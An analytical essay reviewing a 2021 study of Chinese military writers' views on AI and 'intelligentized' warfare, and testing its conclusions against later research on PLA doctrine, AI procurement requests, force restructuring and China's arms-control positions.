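Many writers thought AI would make cognitive warfare more important, and some thought it would matter more than anything else. Cognitive warfare aims to change what an opponent perceives, believes or decides, and so perhaps to win without fighting. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that Chinese writers used the term very broadly. It covered faked sounds and images, tampering with an enemy's command software, and seizing control of its machines. One writer's example was a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which the Russians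 electronically took over six of the thirteen drones, although this did not involve changing anyone's mind.

Some of the material was fanciful. Two writers discussed using electroencephalograms, which record electrical activity in the brain, to "inject" thoughts into it. Another repeated media reports that American forces had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007, and that Russia had a "zombie gun". Chinese editors were willing to print these claims, but that is not evidence that anyone has the weapons.

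Several writers believed that AI would favour whoever attacked first, because faster decisions allow faster strikes and autonomous weapons can hide near their targets long before a war. One called the ability to strike first an "eternal winning mechanism". Some also thought AI would make war more likely, because using robots instead of soldiers saves money and lives, and because cheap weapons could let weak states and terrorists take on strong opponents. Others disagreed because they compared the destructive power of AI weapons to that of nuclear weapons and expected it to lead governments to restrain their use.

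The writers recognized that AI has weaknesses. It depends on electricity, networks and command centres, all of which an enemy can attack. Corrupted data or disguise can mislead it, and it performs badly in unfamiliar situations. Two writers noted that mastering Go does not prepare a machine for combat, because a Go player sees the whole board while a commander has incomplete and contradictory reports.

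### Ethical worries and international rules

Eleven of the 52 articles raised ethical issues. One worry was that autonomous weapons would kill indiscriminately because they feel no compassion and can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Another was that operators far from the battlefield would grow numb to killing and treat war like a video game.

Writers also asked who would be responsible when an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people. The commander, programmer, manufacturer or buyer might be to blame, and sharing the blame among so many could leave nobody feeling guilty. Chen Cong, a legal writer, proposed assigning responsibility according to the system's role. If the system acts alone, as an air defence system might, the developer would be liable. If people and machines decide together, people would answer for human errors. If the system only supplies information, the commander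 would be responsible. The first rule is the most doubtful because it could excuse the commander who chose to switch the system on.

Several writers wanted international rules but gave few details. Yuan Yi went further than most and proposed that a major power be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. Yuan did not say which power.

### What Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded

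Their own main conclusion was that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare, and that it would probably need one before it could write doctrine for using AI. Other surveys support this. Iida also found no consensus on how people and AI should share command, and noticed that Chinese authors had not settled on a name for the arrangement. In Taiwan, Hsieh Yu-lin (2020), writing in an air force journal, placed the PLA at an early stage of observing, exploring and experimenting.

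Pollpeter and Kerrigan expected the PLA to adopt AI and autonomous weapons with little delay despite the lack of doctrine, because of the military benefits, orders from its leaders and the general direction of military technology. They advised the United States to start preparing for a more effective PLA, use more AI itself, and work out how to defend its AI systems from attack. The advice about defence follows most directly from their evidence, since the Chinese articles contain many ideas for corrupting an enemy's data and disabling its computers.

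Pollpeter and Kerrigan were more tentative about what the PLA would do with AI. Because some Chinese writers thought AI would help the weak beat the strong, they suggested that the PLA might see it as a way to defeat the United States. They added that the same writers might have been recognising a danger to China, whose weaker neighbours could use autonomous weapons to resist it. They also thought the PLA might try to strike first with autonomous systems. Pollpeter had already found a preference for striking first in the PLA's space doctrine, so AI may give the PLA a new way to act on an existing preference.

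Perhaps the most original observation in the study is about the Party. The PLA has long claimed that political indoctrination and its soldiers' willingness to sacrifice themselves give it an advantage. If machines do the fighting, that advantage shrinks, and the PLA will need skilled engineers more than brave infantry.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought that the articles on ethics showed some openness to dialogue on arms control, and that talks with Beijing might improve American security. They didn't propose a treaty, and they acknowledged that China had offered little. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, Beijing supported a ban only on lethal weapons that operate with no human control at all, and opposed limits on developing the technology. Pollpeter and Kerrigan judged that this would permit the vast majority of autonomous weapons. Their best evidence of openness was an article by Fu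 Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution, who called for official negotiations. But it appeared in an American magazine, so it shows what a retired diplomat was willing to tell Americans, which may not have been what the PLA thought.

### How far the evidence goes

Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledged the study's largest limits. Newspaper articles may not represent official policy, their authors tend to skip technical problems, and the opinions in them may have little to do with the weapons China is building. The study is therefore good evidence of which ideas were circulating among Chinese military writers, but weak evidence of what the PLA could do in 2021.

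Another problem is that the study counts themes but not opinions. It reports that 34 articles discussed human-machine teaming, but not how many favored human command and how many opposed it, so there are no numbers to support "most" and "a minority". The reference list also names only about 40 of the 52 articles, so nobody else can repeat the coding.

The search terms may also have left out relevant articles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan wrote that they had found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war. Yet on 7 May 2020, within the period they studied, *PLA Daily* (2020) printed a warning on this subject. The writer argued that AI shortens the time for decisions and so makes each side much more inclined to strike first, which puts strategic stability at great risk, and that a misjudgement by an automated system could be catastrophic. The passage refers to "artificial intelligence"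 and uses neither of the two search terms, which may be why they missed it. This one article shows that the danger was a permitted subject in the newspaper they relied on most, though not that the PLA takes it seriously.

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, avoided this problem by reading every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of about 370 articles, 132 discussed military AI. A complete sample also shows how much of the debate concerns AI, which 52 articles chosen by keyword cannot show.

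The section on cognitive warfare uses sources from outside the sample. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite only two articles, from 2014 and early 2017, for the prediction that manipulating an enemy's data will become more common in intelligent warfare. Both articles are about cyberspace and come from a journal that is not among the six outlets. The prediction may well be right, but it can't be evidence of how writers responded to Xi's speech.

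Notes 32 and 48 mistakenly cite a 1998 book chapter by Wang Gungwu about Chinese migrants. The error matters little in note 32, which has two other sources. But note 48 is the only source for the strictest position in the debate, that humans should control autonomous weapons throughout the OODA loop, so readers can't check it. The intended source was probably an April 2019 article by Wang Ronghui, of the PLA's armoured forces academy, which is in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's reference list. According to Iida, Wang Ronghui kept people at the core of the loop, which is a vaguer idea than controlling every step of it.

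### Elsa Kania's earlier work

Pollpeter and Kerrigan recommended the work of Elsa Kania, who had been writing about the subject for several years. She submitted *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* to the US-China Commission for the February 2017 hearing at which Pollpeter spoke about space. The paper covered "intelligentized" warfare eight months before Xi's speech. The PLA's debate is therefore older than the sample, and Xi was endorsing an idea that officers were already discussing.

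That November, *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) described the same expected change from informatized to intelligent warfare. The title refers to a point that some PLA thinkers foresaw, when combat would become too fast for people to follow. Kania expected the PLA to value cooperation between people and machines and to worry about keeping control, but she thought it might be more willing than the American military to take people out of the loop. She could still be right even though Pollpeter and Kerrigan found a majority for human command, because they were reporting what PLA writers said they wanted, while she was judging what the PLA might do to gain an advantage.

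In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), Kania also examined China's investment in robotics, swarms and missiles, and found that the country's "intelligentized" weapons had so far grown out of existing strengths in drones and missile technology. She was encouraged, as Pollpeter and Kerrigan were a year later, that Chinese military scientists had begun to debate safety, law and ethics, but warned that Chinese arms sales could spread the weapons to armies with little regard for the law of war.

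## How the 2021 findings compare with later Chinese doctrine, procurement and organisation

A limited search found nothing Pollpeter has written or said about military AI since October 2021, at either CNA or CASI. His known work since then is about space and missiles. His last known judgements on AI are therefore five years old, and the evidence to test them has to come from other people.

Some of these people have used the study. Bresnick (2024) cited it in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* as evidence that Chinese strategists believe AI will make military operations faster and more effective. Others have cited it for the lack of an official consensus and for Chinese writers' emphasis on human-machine teaming. They mostly treat it as a guide to Chinese opinion.

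### Whether the PLA has a doctrine of intelligent warfare

Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare. A few weeks earlier, Bassler and Noon (2021) had similarly written in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan".

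Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, took a different view without mentioning the 2021 study. Mayer argued that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, had already made intelligent warfare the "dominant paradigm" of future conflict. If so, Pollpeter and Kerrigan were already wrong when they published. They had sampled only press articles, and their references do not include the textbook.

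Pollpeter's earlier method partly supports Mayer, because he and his RAND co-authors ranked books from the National Defense University's press among the most authoritative Chinese sources. But the Academy of Military Sciences, rather than the university, is mainly responsible for writing PLA doctrine, according to a Council on Foreign Relations summary of a 2021 Pentagon report. The Academy publishes its own *Science of Military Strategy*. The PLA's binding doctrine is set out in regulations, which it usually keeps secret. A textbook shows what senior officers learn and may show what the regulations contain, but it is not binding.

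A doctrine would also have to define intelligent warfare and specify which decisions a machine may take. Mayer quotes neither a definition nor such a rule from the textbook. Mayer reads the textbook as presenting AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, not as a reason to delegate them, and suggests that senior leaders could use AI to watch operations in detail. This would leave junior officers with less to decide, as would Yuan Yun's three-level division of command. But Mayer leaves open how far Party ideology will limit the use of AI in decisions, which a settled doctrine would have made clear.

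Bresnick provides better evidence, writing in June 2024, four years after the textbook appeared, that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligent warfare, or on exactly how AI fits into them. He called the definitions "purposefully vague". Official statements supported the idea, including an instruction to the PLA in China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, but they set a goal without explaining how to fight. Judging by public documents, the 2021 finding therefore seems to have held until at least mid-2024.

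The PLA has made more progress in deciding what to use AI for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the Pentagon describes "multi-domain precision warfare" as China's "core operational concept". Under this concept, AI would help the PLA find the weak points in an enemy's system of sensors, networks and command posts, and then strike them. Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought the PLA would probably need to agree on the nature of intelligent warfare before it could produce a concept for using AI, but it seems to have produced at least one without that agreement.

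### What the PLA has been trying to buy

Pollpeter and Kerrigan also predicted that the PLA would adopt AI while still debating how to use it. The most detailed evidence comes from Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown's CSET, who collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In these requests, the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid.

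They picked out the AI-related requests with a list of keywords and a language model, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals. This first report covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and leaves most robots and autonomous vehicles for later ones. Among the things the PLA asked for were:

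- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles;
- a deepfake system that would build a library of samples from video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and use it to replace people's faces in videos;
- software that would use a large language model to gather information from across the internet for influencing particular targets;
- several kinds of software to recognise submarines and other underwater objects from sonar data.

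The requests support some of the 2021 study's more tentative suggestions. Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought the PLA might see AI as a way to defeat the United States, and many of the requests were for ways to find ships and submarines, an area where American forces are strong. They also expected more cognitive warfare, and the deepfake system is a clear example.

The PLA's interest in AI extends to space, Pollpeter's main subject. Some requests were for algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit more precisely, or to help satellites in low orbits observe those in higher ones. Probasco and colleagues caution that the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor detects, and that some of the algorithms may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI in them.

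The figure of 9,000 includes requests for data collection and labelling, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. They did not count the requests by purpose, because many were too vague or had several purposes. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so outsiders can't easily check their reading. Most importantly, the requests show what the PLA wanted, but the researchers could not tell whether the products worked or whether any unit adopted them.

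Most of the budgets were small, and many contractors had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experimentation. It also roughly fits a military that has not decided what AI is for, since building a cheap prototype is one way to find out. The prediction has therefore come true in the weak sense that the PLA started buying before it had a settled theory.

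The two studies seem to disagree about whether the PLA wants AI to make up for its officers' failings. PLA critics use the term "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Pollpeter and Kerrigan reported that none of their 52 articles proposed using AI to compensate for such failings, whereas Probasco and colleagues hold that the PLA values decision-support software partly for that reason. Both could be right, because officers writing about the promise of AI in the PLA's own newspaper may avoid criticising their colleagues' competence. But the later study's claim rests mainly on other research about the PLA's distrust of its officers, and the procurement requests are weaker evidence for it.

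Probasco and colleagues also found requests for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They argue that looser export controls would help the PLA. Pollpeter was more sceptical of export controls in his 2023 testimony, but his evidence was about whether controls can stop a determined country over decades, while theirs is about what the PLA needs now.

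### What Chinese experts think is in the way

CSET's earlier study gives reasons to expect slower progress. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16.

Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. They worried that commanders would not trust recommendations that a system could not explain, that an enemy could corrupt the data used to train it, and that military networks could not carry enough video from drones in real time. Several complained that the PLA lacked common technical standards, so equipment from different makers might not work together. Others thought China did not test its AI systems well enough. Such testing is difficult partly because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it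 might face.

Their most basic complaints were about data. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and its exercises are less intense than real fighting. The PLA may therefore not have enough of the data that writers in the 2021 study called the "new oil".

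Bresnick may make the PLA look somewhat weaker than it is. He counted Chinese authors' recommendations as signs of present weakness because criticising the military can damage their careers, but people also recommend improving things that already work. The articles he studied also stop at the end of 2022. AI has improved a lot since then, and complaints that it cannot reason have become outdated much faster than complaints about paper records. The newer *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi read still acknowledged malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation in 2023.

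The experts Bresnick cited also discussed how AI might cause a conflict to escalate, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan had not found in the articles they reviewed. Most of them thought that new technology could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make escalation harder to control. Bresnick found this discussion partly because his search terms paired AI with "deterrence" and "strategic stability". But the discussion did exist in journals that the 2021 study did not cover.

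The PLA kept experimenting despite these obstacles, which partly explain what it tried to buy. Many of its 2023 and 2024 requests were for software to clean up weak sensor readings or combine data from different sensors. Defense One (2025) reported that the PLA also wants large language models to produce realistic simulations and training scenarios, and described War Skull, a PLA wargaming system in its second generation. Simulated battles could fill some of the gap in combat data, though several of Bresnick's experts doubted that artificial conditions would prepare a system for a real war.

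The newest evidence is also the hardest to check. Trevithick (2026), in *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*, reported a warning that Senator Mike Rounds gave at a defence conference in early December 2026. Rounds said that over the past year China had been building AI into the networks that guide its long-range weapons "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". He sees secret intelligence as a member of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, so the remark deserves some weight, but he gave no examples. If he is right, the PLA has gone well beyond prototypes, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan's prediction has come true in the strong sense as well.

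### The end of the Strategic Support Force

Pollpeter and Kerrigan's prediction about organisation was less accurate. They expected cognitive, cyber and electromagnetic operations to become more important, giving a greater role to the Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. The PLA dissolved the force less than three years later.

Bresnick names the Strategic Support Force's three successors as the Information Support Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Aerospace Force. The Aerospace Force, which the PLA formally established on 19 April 2024, received the space units, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA Aerospace Power*. The Information Support Force is responsible for the PLA's networks, and the Cyberspace Force conducts cyber operations. These three and a logistics force are the PLA's four "arms", which exist alongside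 its four services: the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force. None of the new names refers to psychological warfare, the part of the old force's work closest to the 2021 study's argument.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan were wrong about the Strategic Support Force but may have been right about its space and cyber work. The PLA now has a separate force for each, which suggests that it hasn't lost interest in them. The change could also mean that the PLA thought the old force had managed them badly. AI need not have been a reason for the change in either case. Brendan Mulvaney, CASI's director, who signed the institute's primer, writes that the restructuring is meant to improve joint operations and informatized warfare, and he does not mention intelligent warfare.

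The primer also bears on who commands China's anti-satellite weapons, which Pollpeter could not establish in 2017. Mulvaney lists launches, support for satellites in orbit, surveillance and communications among the Aerospace Force's missions. He mentions "space control", a term American officers use for attacking and defending satellites, only as part of the force's future role. As Director of Research, Pollpeter may have contributed to the primer, but it is not evidence of his opinion.

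### China's position on military AI since 2021

Pollpeter and Kerrigan thought China might be open to international norms, although its 2018 paper for the United Nations had offered little. Beijing used broader language in a 2021 position paper, writing that weapons "must be under human control", calling for people to be involved throughout a weapon's life cycle, and urging countries not to seek "absolute military advantage".

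This is a change of tone, but it may not restrict much. A rule about the whole life cycle would be strict if it required a person to approve each attack, but very loose if designing the weapon and setting its goals were enough, as in one of the 52 articles. China has also been readier to endorse principles than details. In 2023 it joined a general, non-binding call for responsible military use of AI at a conference in The Hague, but in 2024 it declined to endorse a more specific "blueprint for action", also non-binding, at the next conference in Seoul.

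By 2022 the PLA had reportedly refused to discuss the risks of military AI in its official talks with the Pentagon. The US and Chinese governments did hold talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bresnick thought these talks had exposed tensions but were still a step in the right direction. He suggested that the two governments discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, standards for testing military systems, and confidence-building measures.

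In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best support for Pollpeter and Kerrigan's suggestion because it came from Xi rather than a retired diplomat. It was also an easy promise, since neither government was proposing to let a machine make that decision. The agreement does not cover conventional weapons, the subject of most of the articles in the 2021 study. It also does not cover software that advises the person deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, although bad advice could be as serious as a bad order. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes Chinese interest in using AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

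Probasco and colleagues judged in February 2026 that China and the United States were unlikely to make binding commitments. They still favoured talks, which might produce minimum technical standards for decision-support software. Their reason was more specific than anything in the 2021 study. The PLA had asked for systems that would predict political events from news, social media and business data, and a Chinese commander who relied on one in a crisis might mistake an American warning for preparations to attack.
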